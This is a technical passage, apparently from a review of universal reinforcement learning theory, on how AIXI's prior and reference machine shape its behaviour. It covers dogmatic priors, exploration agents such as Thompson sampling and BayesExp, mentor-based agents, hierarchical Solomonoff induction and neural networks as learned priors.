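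If AIXI's prior and the intelligence measure use different universal machines, AIXI can score almost as low as possible. To build such an AIXI, Leike and Hutter start from a computable policy that copies the reward minimiser's actions until discounting makes later rewards negligible. They then give AIXI a dogmatic prior for that policy.

Changing the measure can also make AIXI score badly, and the construction is simpler. If AIXI's first action is a, the new measure can give 99% of its weight to an environment in which a leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, with the remaining 1% on the ordinary mixture. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. One can also choose a universal prior under which an agent that always does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

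Genewein and colleagues still present this measure as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound. That is correct once someone has chosen the machine. The score then measures how well a policy suits the environments that have short programs on that machine, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior's weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but in the class of all computable environments every policy has it. If a challenger does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history that both could have produced. Another environment in the class replays that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever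 if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The challenger does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well as π in every environment.

This environment is computable even when π isn't, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is just as uninformative for much smaller classes of environments. An agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal in the same sense as AIXI.

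### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

No sensible designer would deliberately give 99% of the weight to a threat against pulling the right lever. In an ordinary programming language, the program for ν has to specify π and the punishment as well as the environment it imitates. If this makes it 50 bits longer than the program for that environment alone, the odds on the threat are about one in 10^15, and it will deter the agent only from gains too small to matter. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines that produce their bad priors should count as unnatural.

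It is hard to say what makes them unnatural. Checking for short compilers in both directions between a new machine and a trusted one, U, doesn't settle it. Leike and Hutter report upper bounds on the compiler lengths for the first two priors below, and Leike adds the third.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
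| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on itself, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. At ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run everything that U runs. (The weight of ε/2 in Leike and Hutter's proof would take 8 bits, but Leike's reworked proof uses weights of 1 − ε and ε, which fits the figure of 7.) In the other direction, a simple policy such as "always pull left" adds very little to the compiler's length. The indifference machine fails the test for a long-lived agent, because m is large, but the dogmatic machine can pass in both directions. The more extreme version, in which AIXI obeys for 459 cycles whatever happens, may need a tiny ε and so a much longer compiler, which means the test offers some protection against it.

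The Gödel prior is even harder to detect. It targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward, then follows the one with the highest estimate. Leike's machine also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine's outputs are identical to U's, so comparing outputs would never reveal the difference. But Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot rule out the impossible value. As a result, no program passes its check and AIXItl has none to follow.

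A trap can work with far less than 99% of the weight on the threat. The lever example needs that much because the left lever pays so little. If the left lever paid 0.8 and the right one 0.9, a threat with a little over 11% of the weight would be enough, since 0.89 × 0.9 is about 0.8. So a moderately skewed prior can keep an agent on a policy that is fairly good but not the best, and this is easier to imagine happening by accident. Leike's reworked proof also shows that Bayesian agents that are not universal can be trapped. It pairs each environment in the class with a twin that behaves the same way as long as the agent follows π and punishes deviation, then shifts most of each environment's weight to its twin. This works even for classes too small to contain their own mixture, as long as they contain the twins.

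None of this shows that AIXI would fail with an ordinary programming language as its reference machine. Leike and Hutter claim only that, without further assumptions about the machine, nobody can guarantee that AIXI succeeds, even with a row of levers. On a natural-looking machine, any single hypothesis in which an untried action leads to disaster may have negligible weight, but the agent's choices depend on the combined weight of all such hypotheses, and that total depends on the machine.

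An earlier paper, Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), proved without using a contrived prior that AIXI can remain suboptimal. It extended the proof to any static prior, meaning one that the designer fixes at the start. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), this refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero.

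Leike gives a version of the proof that relies on on-policy convergence, meaning that the agent's estimates of the future reward from its own policy become accurate. In an environment μ, the agent can stay at home and collect a reward of ½ per cycle, or it can go exploring. An expedition that starts in cycle t brings no reward for so long that it is worth at most 1/t. (With a discount factor of 0.99, an expedition that starts in cycle 1,000 lasts 688 cycles.) If the agent explored infinitely often, its estimates at the start of successive expeditions would therefore have to approach zero. But μ is deterministic and its predictions are always correct, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ), and the agent can always expect at least w(μ)/2 from following a policy that is optimal in μ. An agent that maximises expected reward wouldn't choose an expedition that it expects to be worth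 less than that, so after some cycle t₀ it stays at home for good.

A second environment behaves like μ until t₀ but afterwards lets an explorer earn a reward of 1 per cycle. The agent sees the same percepts as in μ and makes the same choices, so it falls short of the best policy by ½ from then on. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent eventually judges its current strategy to be good enough and stops looking for a better one.

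The second environment is also peculiar, since it improves only after the agent has stopped looking. One could reasonably argue that staying at home was the right decision on the evidence, and that asymptotic optimality is too strict a standard. Orseau's proof still shows that covering every computable environment doesn't make a Bayesian agent keep checking whether it is wrong. How long it explores, and how little reward it will settle for, depend on the prior. An agent with an ordinary prior may explore for a long time before it settles, while one with a dogmatic prior may never explore. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which makes the agent start collecting rewards while it still relies heavily on its prior. They suggest adding exploration that expected reward alone would not justify.

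## Can exploration or teaching undo a bad prior?

A single winning pull on the right lever would free an agent from the dogmatic prior. A designer could keep the prior and make sure this pull happens, either by having the agent explore more than expected reward justifies or by having a teacher act for it some of the time.

### Exploring enough to escape any prior

An agent's shortfall is the gap between the value of the best policy from its current position and the value of its own. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. Weak asymptotic optimality, the standard that AIXI fails, requires this only of the average shortfall over all cycles so far. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a third standard, optimality in mean, which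 requires the expected shortfall to shrink to zero.

In one example, one lever always pays 1, the other never pays, and the agent pulls the bad lever only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. By cycle 1,000 it has made ten bad pulls and its average shortfall is approaching zero, so it meets the weak standard. But each bad pull loses at least 1 − γ of the value at that moment, so the shortfall itself keeps jumping back up and the agent fails the strong standard.

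*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe Inq, a policy with random choices that is strongly optimal if the discounting is geometric or similar. Occasional random actions aren't enough, because an agent that acts at random with probability 1/t in cycle t may never learn about something that appears only once every 2^t cycles.

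William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for problems like the two levers. The agent explores by drawing one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. Leike explains why this works with three cases. If the best policy for the drawn environment is also nearly the best in the true one, the draw does no harm. If the drawn environment predicts more reward than the true one can give, the agent finds this out by trying the policy. Environments that predict too little reward lose weight when the agent draws a better one and earns more than they predicted.

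The dogmatic threat predicts too little reward. With ε = 0.01, it has 99.01% of the weight, so about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture instead. The agent then pulls the right lever, and its first win refutes the threat. If each draw governs 459 cycles, this takes about 46,000 cycles on average.

BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, decides when to explore by estimating how much it could learn within one effective horizon if it acted only to learn. It measures this as expected information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of its credences. If the gain exceeds a threshold, which falls toward zero over time, the agent spends one horizon pursuing information and ignoring reward. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. A threat of permanent zero reward doesn't affect the agent while it is ignoring reward. If one pull on the right lever would reveal whether the threat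 was real, the agent expects to gain about 0.08 bits from it, and it will pull once the threshold is below that.

These guarantees don't depend on the reference machine because the proofs assume very little about the prior. The prior must give the true environment positive weight, as any universal prior does, and conditioning then almost surely keeps that weight away from zero. BayesExp also requires a prior with finite entropy, so that the agent has only a finite amount to learn and its bursts of exploration become rarer. (The usual weights 2^(−K(ν)) have infinite entropy, but weights that fall off slightly faster do not.) BayesExp is weakly optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean without that condition.

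The prior still determines how long the agent takes to converge. Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence, and a dogmatic prior with ε set to one in a million would raise the average wait from 46,000 cycles to about 460 million. A designer who can't rule out such a prior doesn't know when the guarantee will begin to matter.

Exploration also reduces reward when the prior is good. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.999, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever every time and falls 0.1 short of the maximum total reward over 100 pulls. Thompson sampling guesses which lever gives 1, tries it, and repeats this until it finds the right one, which takes about 50 tries on average. It falls about 50 short, according to the formula Leike and colleagues give for this case.

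### Exploration in small mazes

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared several of these agents in simulation. Each agent started in the corner of a 10 × 10 maze with one hidden dispenser. The dispenser gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 each cycle the agent spent on its tile. Stepping onto an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. The agent could sense only which neighbouring tiles were walls. All agents had uniform priors and a discount factor of 0.99, and they planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures per decision. The results are averages over 50 runs.

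The agents used one of two hypothesis classes. In the narrow class, the agent knows the layout and is uncertain only about the dispenser's location, so there are 100 hypotheses. In the broad class, it is uncertain about each tile separately. In *AIXIjs*, the thesis behind the article, Aslanides (2017) reports how much of the maze three agents that ignored reward had visited after 200 cycles. One sought information gain, as BayesExp does in its bursts, and the other two sought percepts that were improbable under their mixture.

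| What the agent seeks | Narrow class | Broad class |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Improbable percepts ("Square") | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Improbable percepts ("Shannon") | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

The ranges are one standard deviation. Under the narrow class, the information-seeker has nothing left to learn after it finds the dispenser, so it wanders at random. Under the broad class, finding the dispenser tells it nothing about the other tiles, so it keeps exploring. So even an agent built to explore does so only as far as its prior leaves something uncertain. Seeking improbable percepts is worse for another reason. When Aslanides placed a tile emitting random noise beside the starting point, both agents that seek improbable percepts stayed to watch it.

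The AIXI approximation also explored more under the broad class. The two write-ups differ on whether this helped. The article reports better performance with the broad class, but the thesis reports a lower average reward.

Thompson sampling did badly, despite a guarantee that AIXI lacks. In 50 runs it never found the dispenser before cycle 50. Each draw from the narrow class assumes that the dispenser is on a particular tile, and the best policy under that assumption is to walk there and wait, which is a slow way to search a maze. The planner made this worse because it looked only six steps ahead, so the agent couldn't plan a route to a tile ten steps away. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents a ten-step horizon and 100 milliseconds per action, the gap between them narrowed. The mazes had no traps and every prior was uniform, so the results show how efficiently the agents explore,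 not whether they can escape a dogmatic prior.

### When mistakes are permanent

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position. In a trap every policy is equally bad, so an agent that has fallen into one counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, because any of them might contain high reward.

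Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this warning. Their No Heaven assumption is that the value of the agent's future in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly optimal, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually stops returning to recognisable situations in which some computable policy would have at least a fixed chance of causing the event within a fixed number of steps.

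If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or ends up unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world, like a person, nearly always has some way to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents, in which opportunities to cause the event must make up a positive fraction of all cycles.

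The proof uses the opposite of the dogmatic prior's hell. Suppose the agent tries some dangerous manoeuvre n times and then never again, although opportunities keep arising. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly until attempt n + 1, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it sees the same percepts and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment its shortfall never disappears, so it isn't strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%.

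The theorem has no deadline, so an agent might do useful work for a long time before anything goes wrong. But the guarantee that motivated the exploration has no deadline either. The broad meaning of "inaccessible" is a better reason for caution. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a narrowly defined event could become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with incapacity. Still, all the asymptotically optimal agents they knew of try everything in this sense, even without the No Heaven assumption.

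They conclude that AIXI's habit of giving up exploration looks reasonable, and give a small example. One action always yields a reward of ½. The other either yields 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, or yields 0 forever. The agent gives the "forever" case half of its weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action in the first cycle is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries the uncertain action in cycle 100 and gets 0, the weight on "forever" rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

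Guarantees about regret are stronger, but they require safer environments. Regret is the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for its environment from the start, so falling into a trap adds to regret. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's regret per cycle shrinks to zero, but only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. With a constant discount factor, the agent would also have to be able to recover faster as time goes on.

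### Forced practice

An operator could force the agent to perform a wide variety of actions during a training period while it conditions on the results. The agent would then pull the right lever regardless of what it expected. The operator would need to know which actions are safe to force and which of the agent's hypotheses need testing.

The second requirement is hard to meet. If training lasts a million cycles, a universal prior can give high weight to an environment in which departing from "always pull left" is harmless for a million cycles and leads to hell after that. The operator can refute this hypothesis only by continuing past the millionth cycle, and there is a similar hypothesis for every longer period. The operator also can't refute a hypothesis that predicts an enormous reward for some catastrophic action, because no sensible operator would force the agent to take that action.

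Forced practice therefore helps most when the prior is mediocre. An agent with a good prior would explore sensibly anyway, and no training period of fixed length is long enough to correct every bad prior.

### Asking an advisor

Kosoy (2019) begins *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with two environments that an agent can't safely tell apart by exploring. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per cycle and action b leads to zero reward forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't guarantee a good result, because its first action may end all future reward, so someone has to supply the missing knowledge.

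Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor only has to avoid traps and, in every state, take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent draws hypotheses as in Thompson sampling, but each hypothesis pairs an environment with an advisor who is competent in it. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out. Otherwise, it delegates.

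Watching a competent advisor can remove the dogmatic threat without any evidence about rewards. If pulling the right lever led to hell, the advisor would never pull it. So as soon as the agent sees the advisor pull it, the agent assigns the threat zero probability, whatever reward follows.

Kosoy proves a bound on regret that fully counts losses from traps. If the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations grows by about a factor of ten. However, the theorem covers only a finite list of hypotheses about environments with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't apply to a universal class, which is infinite. The bound also gets worse as the list grows. It holds for each hypothesis on the list, so a low initial weight can't make the agent neglect any of them. The prior's only remaining bias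 is the choice of hypotheses, which must include the true environment and a correct model of the advisor.

### Mentors and pessimism

Cohen and colleagues' alternative, an agent called Mentee, works with all computable environments. It maximises expected reward most of the time and explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. It is more likely to defer the more it expects the mentor's next steps to teach it about the environment or the mentor. Its prior must have finite entropy and must include the mentor's true policy. If the effective horizon is bounded, the probability of deferring shrinks to zero, and in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

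The mentor needn't be an expert, but the designer has to trust it not to explore recklessly. A mentor who picks levers at random would show an agent with a dogmatic prior that the right lever is safe, and the agent could go on to earn 0.90 per pull while its mentor averaged 0.55. If the mentor only pulls the left lever, the agent may never see that the right one is safe and can stay at 0.20 forever. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if its beliefs generalise badly to something neither it nor the mentor has tried.

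Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in 10 × 10 mazes where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 in every later cycle. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Assuming a mentor that knows where every trap is was generous, and the other agents had no comparable help.

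*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger that Mentee leaves open. Its agent keeps the hypotheses with the highest current weights until they cover a fixed share of the total, such as 99%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those hypotheses. The agent asks a mentor whenever a randomly drawn hypothesis about the world, paired with one about the mentor, predicts a value that exceeds this worst case by a random margin. It also asks the mentor whenever the worst-case value is zero.

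If the true environment and the mentor's policy are in the agent's classes, and real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, the agent eventually matches the mentor and almost stops asking. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with a suitable hypothesis class and enough pessimism, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designer doesn't have to be able to define the event, but it must belong to a complexity class chosen in advance.

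Pessimism makes the agent more sensitive to threats in its prior. Suppose the left lever pays a steady 0.8, the right lever pays 0.9, and a threat against the right lever has 2% of the weight. An agent that maximises expected reward pulls the right lever, since 0.98 × 0.9 is about 0.88. An agent that is 99% pessimistic must keep the threat among its top hypotheses, so it rates the right lever at zero and stays on the left. Only the mentor can change this. If the agent already expects the mentor to pull the right lever, and the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it asks the mentor in about 5% of cycles, and one pull by the mentor shows whether the threat is real. If the mentor never pulls the right lever, the 2% threat can keep the agent away from it permanently.

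A mentor who acts normally can protect an agent from disasters that a supervisor, who lets the agent act and steps in when an action looks dangerous, might miss. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise it when an agent begins to carry it out. The mentor can protect the agent from such a sequence without knowing that it exists. But the agent gets no evidence about actions that the mentor avoids out of habit, so its behaviour regarding them still depends on the prior.

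## Can an agent learn a better prior from data?

Exploration and teaching give an agent better observations but don't change its prior. A designer could instead put a hyperprior over several priors, so that the observations determine how much weight each one gets. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayes. The method suits data that come as many separate sequences, such as documents or episodes, because each new sequence tests every prior again in its original form.

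### Scoring priors on a set of sequences

Suppose a predictor forecasts a series of strings by mixing the priors of two reference machines, A and B, which start with equal weight. Each string has a probability of 2^(−10) under A's prior and 2^(−12) under B's, so it multiplies the odds on A by four. After five strings the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and the forecast for the sixth string is almost exactly A's.

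Within a string, each machine also conditions its own hypotheses on the symbols so far, but it resets to its original prior when the next string begins, so only the weights on the machines carry over. The table compares this predictor with one that gives A and B equal weight at the start of every string and carries nothing over.

| Total log loss, in bits | After 5 strings | After 1,000 strings |
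|---|---|---|
| Machine A alone | 50 | 10,000 |
| Machine B alone | 60 | 12,000 |
| Equal average, restarted each time | 53.4 | 10,678 |
| Hyperprior over A and B | 51.0 | 10,001 |

The hyperprior adds one bit in total, because the agent doesn't know at the start which machine is better, while the restarted average adds about 0.68 bits for every string.

### A hyperprior over universal machines

In a single-author preprint of August 2026, Young extends this from two machines to all of them and calls the result Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction. Write P_U(x) for the probability that machine U's output begins with x when U reads random bits. With a hyperprior H that gives each machine a weight, the forecast for the first string is

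P_H(x) = Σ H(U) · P_U(x)

and after the strings x₁ to xₙ the weight of U is proportional to

H(U) · P_U(x₁) · P_U(x₂) · … · P_U(xₙ)

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the strings doesn't affect what the predictor learns. Young wants this property because an ordinary universal predictor that reads a dataset as one long sequence may pick up patterns in the arrangement, such as the strings being sorted. The predictor's form comes from Bruno de Finetti's 1931 theorem, by which any infinite sequence of observations whose order doesn't matter behaves like independent draws from an unknown distribution, with a prior over the possible distributions. Young assumes that a computable version of the theorem holds for these hypotheses, but the existing proofs cover only sequences of real numbers.

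An agent can gain a lot by learning its prior when the strings are short compared with the constant that separates two machines. Suppose each string consists of a hundred 1s, and the password machine copies its input unless the input starts with a thousand zeros. This machine gives each string a probability of about 2^(−100). An agent that uses only this machine and starts afresh each time loses about 100 bits on every string, because no string is long enough to justify the password. Suppose instead that the agent learns from one string to the next, using a hyperprior that gives an ordinary machine a weight of 2^(−40) and the password machine the rest. If the ordinary machine gives each string a probability of 2^(−15), the agent loses about 55 bits on the first string, after which the odds favour the ordinary machine by about 2^45 to 1. It loses about 15 bits on each later string.

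Young's error bound is the dominance inequality one level up. If machine V generated the dataset, dropping every other term from the sum leaves

total loss of P_H ≤ total loss of P_V + log₂(1/H(V))

so the average excess per string shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The bound requires V to have a weight in the hyperprior. A hyperprior over universal machines alone will usually omit it, since most generators are not universal. Young suggests that in this case one can take a universal machine U, find a code of ℓ bits that makes U imitate V, and use 2^(−ℓ) · H(U) as V's weight. This doesn't work as stated. Every string is a fresh run of U, so the code has to turn up again each time, and if ℓ is 20, a thousand strings cost up to 20,000 extra bits instead of 20.

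The simplest fix is to give every machine, universal or not, a weight, which Young's framework allows. Even without this fix, the average excess loss per string converges to zero, although the total can keep growing. By the blending lemma of Leike and Hutter, a mixture with 99.9% of its weight on V's distribution and 0.1% on an ordinary universal mixture is itself universal, so the hyperprior includes it. Its excess loss is at most 0.0014 bits per string, plus a one-time loss that depends on its weight in the hyperprior. The same argument works with 99.99% and so on, which makes the bound on the average arbitrarily small.

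### The choice of machine comes back

Young's result that a mixture of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture also holds in reverse, so the two classes are exactly the same. For the converse, take any universal mixture ξ and any weighted average c of all the universal mixtures. Since c is itself a hypothesis in the class, ξ already gives it some weight. Remove part of that weight, δ, and rescale what is left. Every hypothesis still has positive weight, so the remainder ξ′ is a universal mixture, and

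ξ = (1 − δ) · ξ′ + δ · c

Both parts are averages of universal mixtures, so ξ is one too. The proof still works if the list also includes non-universal machines.

So a designer who chooses a hyperprior has as much freedom over the first string's forecast as one who chooses a machine, and can also choose badly. If the ordinary machine's weight in the example above were 2^(−10,000) instead of 2^(−40), the predictor would need about 118 strings to recover instead of one. Young acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff prediction depends on the machine. Adding a prior over hyperpriors doesn't help, because summing each hypothesis's weight across all the priors reduces any number of levels to a single prior.

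Young observes that after any dataset, the reweighted predictor matches the prior of some universal machine. Training therefore in effect moves the predictor from one reference machine to another that suits the data better. But this is still conditioning on one fixed prior, as in the food inspector's case.

An ordinary universal mixture can do this learning without an explicit hyperprior if it keeps one long record. When the strings all have the same length and the hierarchical predictor's weights are lower-semicomputable, laying the strings end to end turns that predictor into one more lower-semicomputable semimeasure. The ordinary mixture therefore includes it and can fall behind it by at most a constant. Troiani and Murfet prove a sharper bound for well-behaved families with unknown parameters. The probabilities from their single sampling machine stay within a factor of 5.2, or 2.4 bits,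 of the exact Bayesian learner's, however much data arrives. The constant for describing that machine must be added to this gap. In the password example, a predictor that used the password machine but read all the strings as one sequence would recover soon after the tenth string. The hyperprior recovered after one because its designer had given the ordinary machine a weight of 2^(−40), whereas the password machine gives it only 2^(−1,000).

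### A hyperprior can be dogmatic too

For an agent, learning the prior doesn't necessarily remove the threat of hell. Let ξ_π be a dogmatic mixture for the policy π of always pulling the left lever, with a weight of 1 − ε on the threat and ε on the ordinary mixture ξ. Let the hyperprior give weight g to ξ_π and 1 − g to ξ. While the agent obeys, the threat and ξ give any history h the same probability, so ξ_π(h) = ξ(h). The odds between the two priors after h are

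g · ξ_π(h) / ((1 − g) · ξ(h)) = g / (1 − g)

which is where they started. The evidence can't favour either prior, because both gave the same probability to everything that happened.

The hyperprior may still help by lowering the threat's initial weight. With ε = 0.01 and g = ½, the threat has 49.5% of the weight. If the right lever yields 0.90, pulling it has an expected value of 0.505 × 0.90, or about 0.45. An agent whose left lever yields 0.20 will therefore switch, and its first win on the right will refute the threat. If the left lever yields 0.80 instead, the agent will stay with it, and no number of left pulls will make it switch.

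Adding more priors doesn't guarantee that the agent will escape dogmatism. We can turn any hyperprior over universal mixtures into another by moving 99% of each mixture's weight to a dogmatic twin, built from that mixture as ξ_π was built from ξ. The new hyperprior is legitimate because the twins are also universal mixtures. While the agent keeps pulling left, the data shift weight between pairs but leave the ratio within each pair at 99 to 1. The agent's forecasts about the left lever improve exactly as fast as under the original hyperprior. It ends up with a much better prior for prediction but is still just as strongly deterred from pulling the right lever.

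Nobody would build this by accident. A hyperprior that spreads its weight over many unrelated machines also gives some protection against any one of them being dogmatic. But to tell the twins apart, the agent needs data from off the path. Records of other agents pulling the right lever in the same environment would be enough.

### Neural networks as learned priors

Engineers already learn priors from data, in a looser sense, when they train neural networks to predict sequences. Training repeatedly draws a task, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its log loss. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian mixture of the tasks, each weighted by how often training draws it. A network that reached this optimum would therefore behave like a Bayesian whose prior is the training distribution over tasks. Its parameters stay fixed after training,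 so it adapts to a new sequence only through the earlier symbols in its input, which corresponds to Bayesian conditioning.

In small cases, researchers can compute the exact Bayesian answer and compare a trained network's predictions with it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such tests. One used a coin whose bias changes at unknown moments. Over sequences of 256 tosses, the trained networks' total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by around 0.01 nats. Networks trained on one distribution of switching times did worse on sequences with another, and so did the exact Bayesian algorithm that used the training distribution as its prior. The networks had therefore learned the prior as well as how to update it.

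Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, had tried the same approach with a universal machine. They ran random programs in a minimal programming language, for up to 1,000 steps each, and trained several kinds of network on the outputs. Larger networks predicted better, and every network beat a loose benchmark calculated from the programs that generated the sequences. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks absent from their training data. These results are encouraging, but Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

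Random programs mostly produce dull output, so Grau-Moya and colleagues biased the sampling, which raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They prove that this preserves universality. If a computable distribution gives every finite program a positive probability, and the probability of a prefix shrinks to zero as the prefix gets longer, then feeding its samples to a universal machine produces the same prior as feeding coin flips to some other universal machine. They see this as a way to learn a machine suited to human tasks. However, designers still have to choose the reference machine, because they do so when they choose the training programs.

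Training on text written by people is another way to make that choice, and it can produce a surprisingly broad prior. The review by Genewein and colleagues reports that Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed image patches to 48.0% of their size and speech to 21.0%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio, compressed them to 61.7% and 30.3%. This breadth seems to require a large model. A text-trained transformer with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of the images, and *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that small models do well on several kinds of data they have trained on but transfer poorly to others. If the compressed file has to include Chinchilla's parameters, one gigabyte of text grows to about 140 gigabytes, so a prior that large is worth storing only if it will be used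 on far more data.

A network may stop behaving like a Bayesian outside its training distribution. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested networks on sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed badly. The LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, got worse gradually, and the exact algorithm still performed well. The transformers probably failed because of how they encoded position, so the failure isn't inherent to transformers. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) reports that a transformer with 59.5 million parameters traced the execution of unseen programs with no wrong tokens, on traces up to 60 times longer than any in training. The transformer used a scaffolding method called PENCIL, and it ran programs it was given, which is easier than inferring an unknown program from its output.

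Optimisation is a separate obstacle. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random parameters failed to find it. Large language models also depart from the Bayesian ideal. A Bayesian's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make later, but Genewein and colleagues cite tests by Falck and colleagues in which leading models systematically broke this rule.

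### Small average errors and rare tasks

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the extra prediction error of a network whose expected total log loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. If tasks arrive as often as the prior predicts, the network's squared prediction error, summed over a whole sequence, exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most 0.7η on average. For a single task with prior weight w, however, the excess can be of the order of η/w. The paper is an October preprint, and Li and Teng drafted its proofs with AI tools and then checked them.

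Their construction shows how a predictor can nearly match the mixture's expected loss and still fail badly on a particular task. Suppose a task always begins with a prefix to which the mixture gives a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million. Build a predictor that matches the mixture everywhere, except that after this prefix it gives 50/50 forecasts for the next 10,485 symbols. Since the prefix is so rare, the change adds less than 0.01 bits to the expected loss, and no ordinary benchmark would detect it. But on that task each of these forecasts is off by a half, for a total squared error of over 5,000. The ideal mixture's total is at most about 14 if the task's own weight is also about 2^(−20).

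This means the invariance theorem no longer offers much reassurance about the choice of reference machine. If a c-bit compiler translates between two machines, switching machines adds about c bits to the ideal predictor's loss. For a network trained on one machine's prior and tested on another's, Li and Teng bound the loss by a term of the order of c + 4^c · η. With c = 10 and η = 0.01, the second term is above 10,000. This is an upper bound, and typical losses may be far smaller.

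A designer who knows which tasks matter can reduce the error on them by increasing their share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the data, its average excess error is of the order of log₂(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was under the original prior. At a share of 1%, the two terms are 6.6 and 1. The designer has to identify the family in advance, and increasing its share leaves less of the training data for other tasks.

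### From a learned prior to an agent

Training data can include actions that the agent itself would never take, so a learned prior could in principle contain the evidence about the right lever that a dogmatic agent lacks. But using a predictor to choose actions introduces a new error. Suppose the data show experts who know which of two levers pays and always pull that one. The network correctly learns that a pull on the left lever is strong evidence that the left lever pays. If it then acts by sampling from its own forecasts, it pulls left half the time without knowing which lever pays, and treats its own pull as evidence that the left lever does.

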